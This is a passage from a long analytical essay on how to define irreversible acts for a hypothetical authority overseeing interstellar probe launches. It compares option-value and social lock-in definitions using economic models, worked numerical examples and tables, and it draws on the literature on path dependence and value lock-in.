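These verdicts are much better than those of the physical definition, but they depend on the maximum over policies in the formula for R, which assumes that whoever has the power to get back will use it as well as possible. Grinsztajn and colleagues also define reversibility under a fixed policy, as the chance of return given how the agent will actually behave. If the hundred groups had perfect recalls, they could certainly clear the stars of probes by acting together, but if each waits for the others to go first, the chance that they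 will do so is zero. Similarly, under a constitution that everyone could repeal but nobody ever would, the maximum counts every other form of government as still reachable, although the chance of reaching any of them under the fixed policy is zero.

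## Option value: what is lost by committing before learning

The option-value definition counts an act as irreversible if it leaves people unable to act on what they later learn. People rarely want to undo an act unless they have learned something since, and if nothing they could learn would make them want to undo it, they lose nothing by giving up the ability. Economists developed this idea to decide when to fell forests and control pollution. It could give the protecting authority a reason to weight some lost states more heavily than others, which the reachability measure doesn't.

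### The irreversibility effect

Two papers from 1974 started this work. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher called a change irreversible if reversing it would be infinitely costly. In the other, the economist Claude Henry called a decision irreversible if it significantly narrows people's later choices for a long time.

A fixed-purpose probe that stays in the Milky Way might not meet Arrow and Fisher's definition, because a large enough fleet might defeat it at an enormous but finite cost. It easily meets Henry's, but applying that definition requires deciding how long a narrowing of options must last and how large it must be to count. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, also allow for degrees. They describe a lake where trout stay away long after the pollution has stopped, because another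 species has taken their place. On this view, permanent damage is the extreme case of slow recovery, where the delay is longer than anyone's planning horizon.

The main result of the 1974 papers is the irreversibility effect. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people go ahead with a project if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. This makes an irreversible project look too good if people will know more later, because they can use the new knowledge only if they haven't already committed. The effect doesn't depend on people disliking risk. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such projects to some extent.

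Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, state the effect exactly. Let x̂ be the amount people can do now that leaves them freest later. Let x\* be the best amount for people who expect to learn a lot, and x\*\* the best amount for people who expect to learn less. The effect holds if

|x\* − x̂| ≤ |x\*\* − x̂|.

For launches, x̂ is zero, so people who expect to learn more should launch no more than people who expect to learn less. This result is established for all-or-nothing choices, but economists have disagreed about choices of degree, such as how many star systems to settle now. Narain and colleagues argue that it holds for those choices too, apart from a few special cases. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one exception for people who are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The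 dispute matters little for a self-replicating probe because a single launch may settle a whole galaxy, which makes the choice close to all-or-nothing.

### A launch in two periods

Suppose people can give a fixed-purpose probe one of two purposes, A or B, and think A is right with probability 0.6. The resulting future is worth 100 if the purpose is right and 10 if it is wrong. If they wait one period, they learn which purpose is right but lose a share e of what they could have settled. Never launching is worth zero.

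If they launch now, they should choose A, which is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64.

If waiting loses a fraction e of everything within reach, it is worth 100(1 − e). That is better than launching now as long as e is below 0.36, so waiting is still better even if it loses a third of everything within reach.

Two measures of what they gain by waiting are in common use, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows how they differ. The quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that people wait. If they waited and learned nothing, they would still choose A and would get 64(1 − e). The quasi-option value is therefore

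100(1 − e) − 64(1 − e) = 36(1 − e).

The other measure is the Dixit-Pindyck option value, named after two economists who studied business investment. It is the value of the best plan when people may wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when they must launch now or never:

max[64, 100(1 − e)] − 64.

This comes to 36 − 100e while waiting is better, and zero otherwise.

| Share lost by waiting (e) | Value of waiting | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Better choice |
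|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 36 | 36 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 90 | 32.4 | 26 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 70 | 25.2 | 6 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 50 | 18 | 0 | Launch |

In this example the two measures agree only when waiting loses no value. To decide whether to wait, people should compare the 64 from launching now with the sum of two values, not with the quasi-option value alone. At e = 0.1, the quasi-option value is 32.4. The chance to launch later is worth another 57.6 even if people learn nothing, and Traeger calls this the simple option value. The sum is 90, so people should wait.

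The authority would have very different powers under the two measures. The Dixit-Pindyck value is positive only when waiting is the better choice overall, so an authority that used it to block launches would be blocking those it judged unwise after weighing all their benefits and drawbacks. The founders meant to withhold this power. The quasi-option value is a better candidate because it measures only what people lose by being unable to use what they learn. In the last row of the table, it is still 18 even though launching is the right choice.

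The case for waiting gets stronger if a wrong purpose is worse than an empty universe. If it is worth −100 instead of 10, launching now is worth only 20, and waiting is better until e reaches 0.8. In general, if p is the probability that the chosen purpose is right, r the value if it is right and w the value if it is wrong, waiting is better when

e < (1 − p)(1 − w/r).

These payoffs are invented, and even on Earth economists have few good estimates of option values. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which the quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a small survey (158 respondents) about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for another year before deciding was worth more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement.

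### What waiting costs

The size of e depends on what people think they lose by waiting. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) measures this loss in potential lives. He assumes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could power computers running simulated human minds, every second of delay would mean losing about 10²⁹ potential lives. If each star instead supported ten billion biological humans, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives per second.

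Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than launching early, even though these figures seem to make a strong case for launching at once. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades loses only a tiny part of the whole. He calculates that, for someone who wants to maximize total well-being, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, which means a year's delay loses about a billionth of the total. One rough guess that includes the social harms of delay gives the same figure.

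Ord counts only the galaxies that pass beyond the cosmic horizon, and gets a loss rate about a fifth of Bostrom's. He concludes there is no real reason to rush. Losing 1% of the reachable universe would take 50 million years. The share lost reaches about 20% after a billion years and 80% after ten billion. People in the example should stop waiting when the loss reaches 36%, which is well over a billion years away. The proportions are much the same for any top speed above 2% of light speed.

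The formula also gives how confident people would need to be in purpose A for launching now to be the better choice. The last column uses the higher of the two cost estimates.

| Delay | Galaxies lost (Ord) | Loss at a billionth a year | Confidence needed to launch now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 99.999% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 10% | 89% |

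Few people are 99.999% confident about anything in ethics, so on these figures the option-value case for a 10,000-year reflection is very strong. But the figures hold only if society survives the wait. If the risk of extinction is 0.45% per century, the chance of dying out within 10,000 years is about 36%, which cancels the whole advantage of waiting. The loss from galaxies passing the horizon is trivial by comparison. The argument for waiting therefore depends heavily on achieving existential security, Ord's first stage.

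Some people would also weigh delay differently. Someone who values benefits 1% less for each year they are delayed should refuse to wait longer than about 45 years in the example. Bostrom considers people who care only about those who already exist or will come to exist anyway. If nobody alive now will live to see space settled, these people have little reason to care when settlement begins. But if longer lives are possible, they have a strong reason to hurry, because everyone now living might die during a 10,000-year delay. Bostrom thinks they would have to balance speed against safety.

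### Whether option value can define irreversibility

In these models, economists decide what is irreversible before they calculate anything. Traeger writes x = 1 for going ahead with a project and adds the rule that x = 1 in the first period forces x = 1 in the second. Without that rule, people who launched with purpose A and then learned that B was right could switch. If they could switch without loss, launching now would be worth 100 instead of 64. The difference of 36 is the value lost by being unable to switch, and it measures how much irreversibility matters to people once they know that the act is irreversible.

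One could try defining an act as irreversible whenever its quasi-option value is positive. This explains some of the test cases well. Nobody can bring Voyager 1 back, but it is hard to think of a discovery that would make anyone want to, so launching it lost no option value. The definition also gives the right results when the stakes stay fixed and only the chance of undoing the act changes. The loss is 36(1 − e) for the fixed-purpose probe, and zero for a probe with the same purpose and destination that people can certainly redirect once they learn more.

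If a society is certain of its values, p is 1 and the quasi-option value is zero, so on this definition it loses nothing by launching. But the probe would settle the same stars and ignore the same orders as before. The definition also leaves the authority less able to stop people the more certain they are, although MacAskill argued for the long reflection because people may be badly wrong without knowing it.

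The same happens if people cannot learn. As the OECD says in general terms, delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve people's ignorance. Suppose the truth emerges with probability q while people wait, and otherwise they learn nothing. Waiting is then worth (1 − e)(64 + 36q). To wait, people should accept a loss of at most 22% if q is 0.5, and about 5% if q is 0.1. If a government has banned moral debate, q may be zero, and the authority would have no reason to stop any launch, even though such societies most need protection.

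One fix is for the authority to use its own probabilities instead of the launchers'. Its founders could agree that it will never treat any purpose as more than 99% likely to be right. People should then wait until e reaches 0.009, which takes nine million years at a billionth a year. The authority would also have to assume that learning is possible. This fix seems reasonable because rival factions need only agree that some doubt is justified, and each already doubts the others. A group that is certain of its values would correctly object that the authority is acting on a moral view the group rejects.

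Fisher and Hanemann also assume that information comes with time or from separate research, whatever people decide to do. That may not hold for space, because people may learn some of what they want to know about settling other stars only by settling a few. Waiting would then have a low q, and a small launch that they could stop might teach them more than another thousand years at home. This supports experiments with recallable probes, but gives little support to launching a fixed-purpose probe, which could not use the lessons it sent back.

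Option value also measures one kind of loss poorly. Sunstein separates the economists' conception of irreversible harm from one based on environmental ethics, in which people lose something unique that they cannot properly compare with money or other goods. Someone who grieves for an extinct species of tiger is not mainly regretting the lost chance to visit it. The launch example puts every future on a single scale from 0 to 100. If a probe destroyed the only other life in the Galaxy, some people would deny that any number on that scale could represent the loss. But the ethical conception gives no guidance on what to do about such a loss, so the authority would find it difficult to use as a rule.

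### Losses on both sides

Launching early prevents people from using what they later learn about purposes, while waiting puts galaxies permanently out of reach. Arrow and Fisher's definition therefore applies to both. Sunstein finds the same problem throughout environmental policy, where he says people often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". If a government leaves oil in the ground for five years, the use of that oil during those years is lost forever. A rule against irreversible harm can therefore forbid both drilling and not drilling.

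Economists have studied climate policy more than any other case. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes two conflicting ways for a country to keep its options open. It can emit less now, in case the damage turns out to be serious and permanent. Or it can put off buying pollution controls, because it cannot get its money back if the damage turns out to be small. Later models differ on which consideration is stronger, so a government cannot decide what to do just by knowing that both choices are irreversible.

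Fisher and Hanemann also study harm that results from failing to act, which they call a sin of omission. A polluted lake, for example, may have a critical period after which it is too late to control the pollution. Every distant galaxy similarly has a last date on which a probe can leave and still reach it. If we counted all such losses equally, we would have to condemn delaying a launch to reflect, as we would under the starting-state baseline.

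The answer is clearer if we compare how much people can do with new information after each choice. Fisher and Hanemann define option value as the difference between the value of information if people act and its value if they don't. In the launch example, information is worth 36(1 − e) to people who wait and nothing to people who have launched a fixed-purpose probe. So launching, not waiting, keeps people from using what they learn, even though waiting loses galaxies.

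For a galaxy that is about to pass out of reach, however, the option-value definition counts waiting as the irreversible choice. If people wait, they may learn exactly what they should have done with the galaxy, but it will be too late to act. If they send a probe that accepts later instructions, they can still use what they learn.

Henry's definition avoids some of this because it requires a significant narrowing of choices. Losing 0.0002% of the galaxies over 10,000 years is hardly significant, while committing a whole galaxy to one use seems significant. That matches the expected verdicts, but only if people measure significance by the share lost. Someone who counts lost lives, as Bostrom does at first, would find the narrowing enormous in both cases.

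The authority could also treat the lost galaxies as an insurance premium. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) describes precaution as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while new information comes in. By Ord's figures, reflecting for 10,000 years would forfeit about two millionths of the reachable universe. That share is small, but the people who give up their own plans for those galaxies may not be the people who want the insurance.

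### Keeping the option with a waiting probe

A waiting probe seems to avoid the choice between launching and learning, because it can leave at once and get its instructions later. Fisher and Hanemann contrast fixing every later decision at the start with making each decision when people have the latest information. Launching a fixed-purpose probe follows the first approach, while launching a waiting probe is an attempt to keep the second available after launch.

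How much option value a waiting probe keeps depends on its reliability. Let k be the probability that the probe is still waiting when instructions arrive and then carries them out. If failure is worth nothing, the probe is worth 100 × k units to people who will learn the truth, so launching it is better than launching a fixed-purpose probe if k is above 0.64. Information is worth 36 × k units after the launch. If k is 0.9 and delay loses almost no value, people lose 3.6 units of option value by launching the waiting probe, compared with 36 for a fixed-purpose probe.

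Waiting at home is much harder to beat, because it is worth 100(1 − e). The probe is the better choice only if its chance of failure is smaller than e. For a 10,000-year reflection with a loss of a billionth a year, e is one in 100,000. The receiver, the stored resources and the chain of command would together need less than a one in 100,000 chance of serious failure over those 10,000 years. Copying errors, forged orders and hostile rivals make this very hard to achieve. A waiting probe can therefore keep most of the option value and still be the worse choice, because waiting at home keeps almost all of it with very little loss.

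The case for launching early is stronger for galaxies that will soon pass out of reach. If a probe leaves just before its target does so, people at home can still send it instructions for about two billion years. Without the probe, they would lose the galaxy entirely, so even an unreliable probe could be worth sending if its failures did no harm. However, few galaxies pass out of reach each year, so this supports allowing a few carefully chosen launches rather than sending probes everywhere.

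Every distant probe also has a date after which new instructions can't reach it. Ord thinks a civilisation would need to set its outposts on a good course before they become isolated from one another. After that date, a waiting probe must either do nothing forever or follow some default. If its builders chose a default use before launch, the probe has a fixed purpose, though one that takes effect billions of years later. The builders could instead let the probe reflect for itself, but then people at home would no longer make the decision.

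Another objection is that people may learn less once the probes have left. In the formula, the chance of learning the truth is the same whether or not probes have been launched. In practice, anyone who expects to profit from a particular answer has a reason to push for it, and whoever controls the transmitter has a reason to declare the reflection finished early. These motives would exist without a launch, but there would be less to seize. If launching reduced the chance of learning from certainty to one half, the waiting probe would be worth at most 82, even with perfect hardware.

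### The remaining cases

The ability to recall a probe preserves option value only if people learn the truth in time to use it. Suppose the truth is equally likely to emerge in any year of a 10,000-year reflection. A probe going to the nearest star at a tenth of light speed has a recall window of 38 years, so there is only a 0.4% chance that people will learn the truth before the window closes. If the probe then uses up the system quickly, the ability to recall it has preserved almost none of the option value. For a probe going to Andromeda, the window covers the whole reflection. At nearby stars, Barlow's slow probes preserve more option value, because they use so little of each system that people could still change course long after arrival.

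Building the launcher loses little option value beyond the other uses of Mercury, and it gives people a choice they did not have before. That conclusion would change if the authority used another definition that Sunstein finds in economics, under which an investment is irreversible if people cannot recover what they spent on it. Building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would then be one of the most irreversible acts in history, while launching a five-kilogram probe would hardly count as irreversible.

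| Case | Expected verdict | Option value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | Allow | Practically none |
| Fixed-purpose probe | Block | Large, but zero for people who are certain or cannot learn |
| Recallable probe | Allow, if the recall is reliable | Small if people learn before it is too late to stop |
| Waiting probe | Depends on who can send it instructions | Small for those who can, large for everyone else |
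| Many groups launching | Block | Large together, though each group may see none |
| Building the launcher | Allow | Little beyond the other uses of Mercury |
| Not launching | Allow | Tiny as a share, but permanent |

The case of many groups is harder for this definition than the table suggests, because the models have a single decision-maker. Suppose each of a hundred groups is as unsure of its purpose as the people in the example, and believes that whoever launches first will take everything. Waiting is worth 100 to a group only if none of the other 99 launches first. If each of them has a 0.45% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 36%, and waiting is no longer better than launching. Every group may want to learn more and expect each of its rivals to wait, and still have good reason to launch at once.

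## Social entrenchment: who can still change course

The social-entrenchment definition counts an act as irreversible if it produces lock-in, which depends on what people will do as well as what they could do. This makes it suit cases like the hundred rival groups. Much of the theory comes from economists and political scientists who studied less dramatic cases, such as the width of railway tracks.

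### How early choices harden

In an encyclopedia article, the economic historian Douglas Puffert defines path dependence to mean that economic outcomes depend on earlier outcomes, not only on current conditions. The engineer George Stephenson built early railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had worked with that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle. Most later engineers have preferred a broader gauge, yet over half of the world's railways still use Stephenson's. None of the original track remains in use, but railways never replace all their track and wheels at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones, and each new line has to fit its neighbours.

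In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. When one side gets far enough ahead, everybody else joins it. Nobody can predict which side will win, because a small event, such as a dog running into the road, might decide it, and the winning side may not be the better one.

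Arthur's model has two technologies and two equally common types of buyer, who arrive in random order. In Puffert's numerical version, buyers get 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier buyer of the same technology. At first, people buy what they prefer, and the lead drifts back and forth at random. But once one technology leads by more than 20 buyers, even people who prefer the other get more from the leading one. On average, this happens after about 440 purchases. From then on the lead only grows, and so does the cost of reversing it. At a lead of 100, a government would have to pay more than 8 to win back each buyer who preferred the losing technology, and more than 12 to win over each of the others.

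In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) adds that people's expectations about later buyers can make lock-in worse. A group that expects its rivals to launch probes is in a similar position, since its own launch gives them more reason to follow.

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), Paul Pierson uses "path dependence" more narrowly, for processes in which each step makes it harder to switch to another path. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it could settle at any value. If the first ball is red, the expected final share of red rises from a half to two thirds. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, no single draw can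 change the expected share by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so anyone who wants to influence the result has to act early.

Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this. Laws bind everyone in a territory, so people who dislike them cannot simply switch to a competitor, as customers can. Those who hold power can use it to rewrite the rules and gain more. Politicians face the drawbacks of a reform now, while the benefits may arrive after someone else takes office. They also deliberately make institutions hard to change in order to constrain their opponents, even if this limits their own options.

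In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, two other economists, Liebowitz and Margolis, object that most path dependence does not show that anything has gone wrong. An early choice may be harmless, like parting one's hair on the left for life. It may turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. Or it may turn out badly even though people knew of something better and had a feasible way to get it. Only this last kind would show that markets fail, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare, because somebody can usually make money by preventing it. Suppose one technology is worth 10 to its first buyer and 19 after 90 purchases, while its rival starts at 4 but would be worth 31 after as many purchases. If buyers consider only today's value, they all choose the first. But the rival's maker could sell it below cost until it caught on and recover the loss later.

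Pierson replies that this remedy works poorly for political institutions, because nobody can patent a constitution or raise capital against the benefits it will bring in a century. This seems right, but the dispute is mainly about efficiency, and the protecting authority has a different concern. If people launch a fixed-purpose probe and later discover that its purpose was wrong, Liebowitz and Margolis would not call the launch inefficient, provided nobody could have known at the time. The long reflection is meant to give people a chance to discover such mistakes before they commit.

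### What counts as lock-in

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill rejects defining a locked-in state as one that society cannot leave, because this misses some of the most important cases. The people in power may be able to change society but never do so, as when a constitution stays in force because nobody is willing to repeal it.

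MacAskill also considers calling a state locked in if it will very probably last. This definition would leave out a society stuck in an endless cycle of booms and busts, as well as an event that strongly influences the long run without immediately fixing anything. For example, which country comes to dominate the world could make a large difference to the distant future, even though that country's system of government might change many times.

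The definition he prefers comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and is much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. The paper applies the same idea to values. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

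Finnveden and colleagues use "lock-in" more broadly than Holden Karnofsky, who reserves it on his blog Cold Takes for cases where key things about society, such as who is in power, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. For Finnveden and colleagues, a locked-in society may keep changing as long as people can now tell roughly where it will end up. MacAskill points out that they draw no sharp line, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable". Lock-in is then a large amount of predictable path dependence.

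Suppose, for example, that ten sets of values are equally likely to decide how people eventually use the Galaxy. Any guess about which set will prevail has a 90% chance of being wrong. If a launch makes one set 91% likely, the best guess has only a 9% chance of being wrong, so the launch has caused a lot of lock-in. But if a regime had already made its own values 95% likely and a launch raises this to 97%, nearly all of the lock-in happened before the launch. These numbers are invented, and the authority would have to estimate the real ones.

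MacAskill thinks such a regime is possible because the usual causes of political change could stop working. Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, new inventions upset the balance of power, and foreign rivals interfere. A world government could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do practically any intellectual work, to enforce a constitution without relying on human successors. It would train an AGI to uphold the constitution, store copies in many places, and occasionally reload the original to check that the systems in use still had the same goals. Rulers might also live indefinitely or choose the values of the next generation, who would then have no wish to rebel.

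The regime does not need all this at the start. A government that can hold power for ten years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such periods cover 10,230 years, and 27 cover more than a billion. If the government has a 99% chance of surviving each period, it has a 76% chance of surviving all 27. A government with a steady 1% risk of falling each century has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. The argument therefore holds only if the regime's risk of falling in any given century keeps shrinking, and a long record of survival would not be enough to show that it will.

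### The argument from first settlement

Even without a world government, the way people first divide up the stars could settle a great deal. MacAskill's argument has three premises:

1. Star systems are defense-dominant, meaning that holding one is much easier than taking it, and this remains true however far technology advances.
2. The first owners therefore keep their systems for as long as they like and choose who gets them next.
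3. Later sales and gifts start from what the first owners hold, so the final distribution depends heavily on the original one.

If all three are true, the rule for the first allocation matters enormously. Under "finders keepers", the stars go to whoever is most powerful when settlement begins, while an auction favours whoever is richest then. A more principled procedure could still be misguided, and people might have to live with it forever.

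The main argument for defense-dominance is that invaders have to stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes a version in which an invasion fleet has to carry and accelerate its own braking fuel, because nobody at the destination will help it slow down. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, the fission rocket weighs about a million times as much as the 30-gram payload it brings to rest from half the speed of light. At that ratio, an invader would have to launch a billion tonnes to deliver 1,000 tonnes of weapons, while the defender's weapons would already be there. Invaders 100 light years away would also see the defences as they were a century ago, and after the attack they would wait another century to learn whether it had worked.

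These points apply only to attackers who want to take a system. A missile meant to destroy a system does not need to brake, and a laser gives no warning because no signal can arrive before the beam. An owner might therefore find it easy to keep out invaders but very hard to prevent destruction. This would weaken the claim that first owners last forever, but it would give the protecting authority little reassurance, since no one could recover the star system in usable condition.

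The research behind the premise is thin. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Beren Millidge says he is not a physicist and may be wrong about specifics. An unsigned physics review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raises nine objections to the essay, three of which it rates as major. According to the review, one calculation about the spread of light is off by a factor of ten billion, though the essay's main conclusion may survive. A larger difficulty for MacAskill is that Millidge discusses wars between galaxies, whereas between neighbouring stars an attacker's information might be only about four years old.

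The defender's advantage also has to be large enough. One rough guess is that a defender needs only a fifth of the attacker's resources, and perhaps only a twentieth. At five to one, six equal powers together could still defeat a seventh, and a power with ten systems could conquer neighbours that had one each. Defense-dominance would therefore protect an even division of the stars better than a very uneven one. It would also give little protection to a probe that had just arrived and not yet built defences, so a rival arriving a few years later might have a good chance of taking the system.

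MacAskill acknowledges that defenders have had the advantage before, with castles and later with trenches, until attackers found ways to overcome them. He replies that invention may eventually run out, and whatever balance between attack and defence exists at that point could last. But nobody knows which side it will favour.

Another objection to the premise that first owners keep what they claim is that the owners may change in every way that matters. A message would take about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and a reply would take as long again. Colonists that far apart would presumably develop different values, and some might come to oppose everything their founders wanted. The founders would then have determined the colonists' ancestry but very little else about them.

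The objection that values may drift is strong for human colonists but much weaker for fixed-purpose probes, since good error correction would preserve their goals along with everything else. Colonies run by AI could also keep copies of their founding AI and check themselves against it. Even where drift occurs, it doesn't give control back to people at home. Finnveden and colleagues' definition doesn't count a galaxy as locked in if its values drift unpredictably, even though nobody may be able to steer it.

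Trade could correct a bad allocation by letting a group buy a star it would use better than the current owner, but the buyer needs something to offer in return. A group that arrived too late to claim any stars may have little. The first owners end up with either the stars or whatever they accepted in exchange, which is why MacAskill expects the starting allocation to keep its influence. Defense-dominance would also make sales harder to enforce, because a seller who took payment and refused to leave would be very difficult to evict. MacAskill thinks countries could bind themselves with treaties that their own AIs enforce. Owners of star systems could presumably do the same, but a treaty nobody could break would be another form of lock-in.

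The premise about trade seems the most secure of the three. The premise that early owners persist is plausible for machines but doubtful for people. The weakest premise is that defense will always be stronger than attack. Without it, conquest could keep changing who controls territory for as long as anyone was willing to fight.

### Control before departure

Who holds power may be settled before any probe leaves. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill warns that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority by taking unclaimed resources within the solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from it. A group that captured much of that energy could outgrow everyone else without fighting.

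A forum post on space governance develops this into a three-stage argument. One actor might gain control of the Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, one might gain control of the Sun's energy by building a Dyson swarm. The competition moves on to the Galaxy only if nobody does that either. The author guesses that about 70% of the long-term future will depend on the contest for the Earth and about 30% on the contest for the Sun, so almost none of it will depend on interstellar travel.

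The post gives the Sun so much weight because a swarm of solar collectors helps to build itself. In its example, a group invests $500 million in collectors and uses their power to make more. After four years it has about 80 times the original area, so a rival starting from nothing would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also interfere with anyone who tried to skip this stage and head straight for the stars. If a rival used lasers to push its ship and later to slow it down, the leader could block the beam, and the ship would fly past its destination.

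One critic thinks growth on Earth alone could give somebody a decisive lead, so the swarm would add little. Another doubts that anyone would get a long head start, because any group able to build self-replicating industry would already be racing to expand, not sitting idle for a year. Others point out that most of the technology does not exist, and that developing it would take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. A power on Earth might also be able to destroy a huge structure in space with a fairly cheap projectile.

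If a decisive lead comes from growth on Earth, lock-in happens even earlier than the post suggests, and launching a probe matters even less. The argument from racing has the opposite effect, because if several groups keep pace, several will have launchers, and what they do with them is still undecided. The percentages are guesses, but a weaker claim is enough to be a problem for the authority. Whoever owns the only launcher decides who may leave, and can start using that power as soon as the launcher is finished.

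Allowing the launcher therefore seems right only if no single group controls it. Ownership can reverse the verdict under this definition. It made no difference under the others, except for the reachability measure when it counts each group's powers separately.

### Applying the definition to the cases

A fixed-purpose probe launched by an open society causes a lot of lock-in if nobody is likely to overtake or defeat it later. The same probe adds very little if it is launched by a regime that has fixed its values at home, because the Galaxy's future was already nearly settled. The definition therefore gives the authority hardly any reason to intervene, even though people still can't call the probe back and it will still use up every star it reaches. That conflicts with one of the two fixed points among the test cases.

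Part of the conflict disappears if the regime is less secure than it looks. Suppose that, without a launch now, it has a 50% chance of falling before it settles the stars. Launching now could raise its chance of shaping the Galaxy from 50% to nearly 100%, because its probes would keep spreading its values even after a revolution at home. The authority would then have good reason to block the launch. If the regime really is permanent, the conflict remains. An authority using this definition would have had to stop the regime from entrenching itself, which would mean interfering in ordinary politics.

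Social entrenchment also changes how reversible the recallable probe is. Suppose the recall works 90% of the time if someone sends the order, but there is only a 20% chance that anyone in power will be willing to send it. The chance of a successful recall is then 18%. Willingness may well decline after launch, as investors come to depend on the new settlements and officials build careers on managing them. Pierson would expect changing course to become harder each year as this continues, even if the probe's receiver still works.

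For a probe that waits for instructions, the verdict depends on whether the authority considers how people will use the stars or who gets to decide. Little becomes locked in if every group has a say in the instructions, but a company that controls the transmitter alone gains much the same advantage as the owner of the only launcher.

The hundred groups' launches rule out a common plan, but if star systems are easier to defend than to attack, a hundred different sets of values might survive side by side for billions of years. This would not be global value lock-in as Finnveden and colleagues define it, because powerful actors would still hold many different values, but the division itself would be locked in. People who fear one faction ruling everything might therefore welcome the launches, while those who hoped humanity would agree on a single plan would have lost their chance.

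The result changes again if defense-dominance fails. One of the hundred groups might then conquer the rest, and the launches would only have delayed the loss of variety. A common government could perhaps prevent this by ordering all the groups to recall their probes at once. Pierson notes that governments can sometimes move everyone onto a new path together, as Britain did when it adopted metric units, but he warns that this was a fairly easy case because the main difficulty was getting people to switch at the same time. Recalling the probes would also require each group to give up a share of the Galaxy.

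| Case | Expected verdict | Lock-in added |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | Allow | None |
| Fixed-purpose probe | Block | Large in an open society, small under a regime that is already permanent |
| Recallable probe | Allow, if the recall is reliable | Depends on whether anyone will send the order |
| Waiting probe | Depends on who can send it instructions | May settle who decides, but not what they decide |
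| Many groups launching | Block | Settles the division of the stars, though variety may survive |
| Building the launcher | Allow | Possibly very large if one group owns it |
| Not launching | Allow | Little from the lost galaxies, but society at home may harden |

The last row gives some support to Hanson's worry that reflection might never end. The lost galaxies have almost no bearing on social entrenchment, but a body that can veto departures for 10,000 years might become impossible to remove. On this definition, founding the protecting authority ought itself to be examined for lock-in.

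### Forecasting politics over immense times

To apply the definition, the authority must estimate how likely various societies are to exist thousands or millions of years from now, both with a launch and without it. Arthur's model suggests these estimates will be hardest to make early on, when they matter most, because a small, unpredictable accident can decide which technology gets ahead. Once one has a large lead, the outcome is easy to predict but very expensive to change. The authority could therefore be confident of many cases of lock-in only after they had happened.

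Historical evidence covers far too short a period. Pierson cites research by Theda Skocpol on large American voluntary associations. Of 40 founded before 1900, ten still met her membership threshold, usually 1% of the population, a century or more later. That is good evidence that organisations can outlast enormous social change, but the other 30 had fallen below the threshold. A century is also only a hundredth of the length of the reflection that MacAskill once imagined.

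Suppose one adviser to the authority thinks a regime has a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing each year, and another thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance. The first gives it about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, and the second gives it a 99% chance, so they would disagree about whether the regime had locked in its values. They would learn almost nothing about who was right by watching the regime survive for 50 years, because the first would have given that a 95% chance and the second a 99.995% chance.

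Karnofsky calls his own case for lock-in "pretty hand-wavy", and it is backed by informal notes rather than a detailed technical report. MacAskill's reasons to expect less upheaval in future are good reasons to take lock-in seriously, but they don't provide probabilities precise enough for the authority to ban one launch and permit another.

The authority could use simpler rules instead. MacAskill suggests that new space laws could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, or allow it only when inspectors can verify that its purpose is scientific and not to acquire resources. These rules would allow Voyager 1 but not a fixed-purpose probe sent by one group. Inspectors would need to know what was on board, but would not have to predict political developments.

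He also favours laws that expire unless people renew them, and quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Applying this to the authority would partly answer the worry that it would last forever. If its mandate lapsed every 19 years, people would have to renew it more than 500 times over 10,000 years. If each renewal had a 99% chance of passing, the authority would have about a 0.5% chance of lasting the full 10,000 years, and a fixed-purpose probe could leave as soon as one vote failed.

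## Why the verdicts diverge, and whether a combined definition does better

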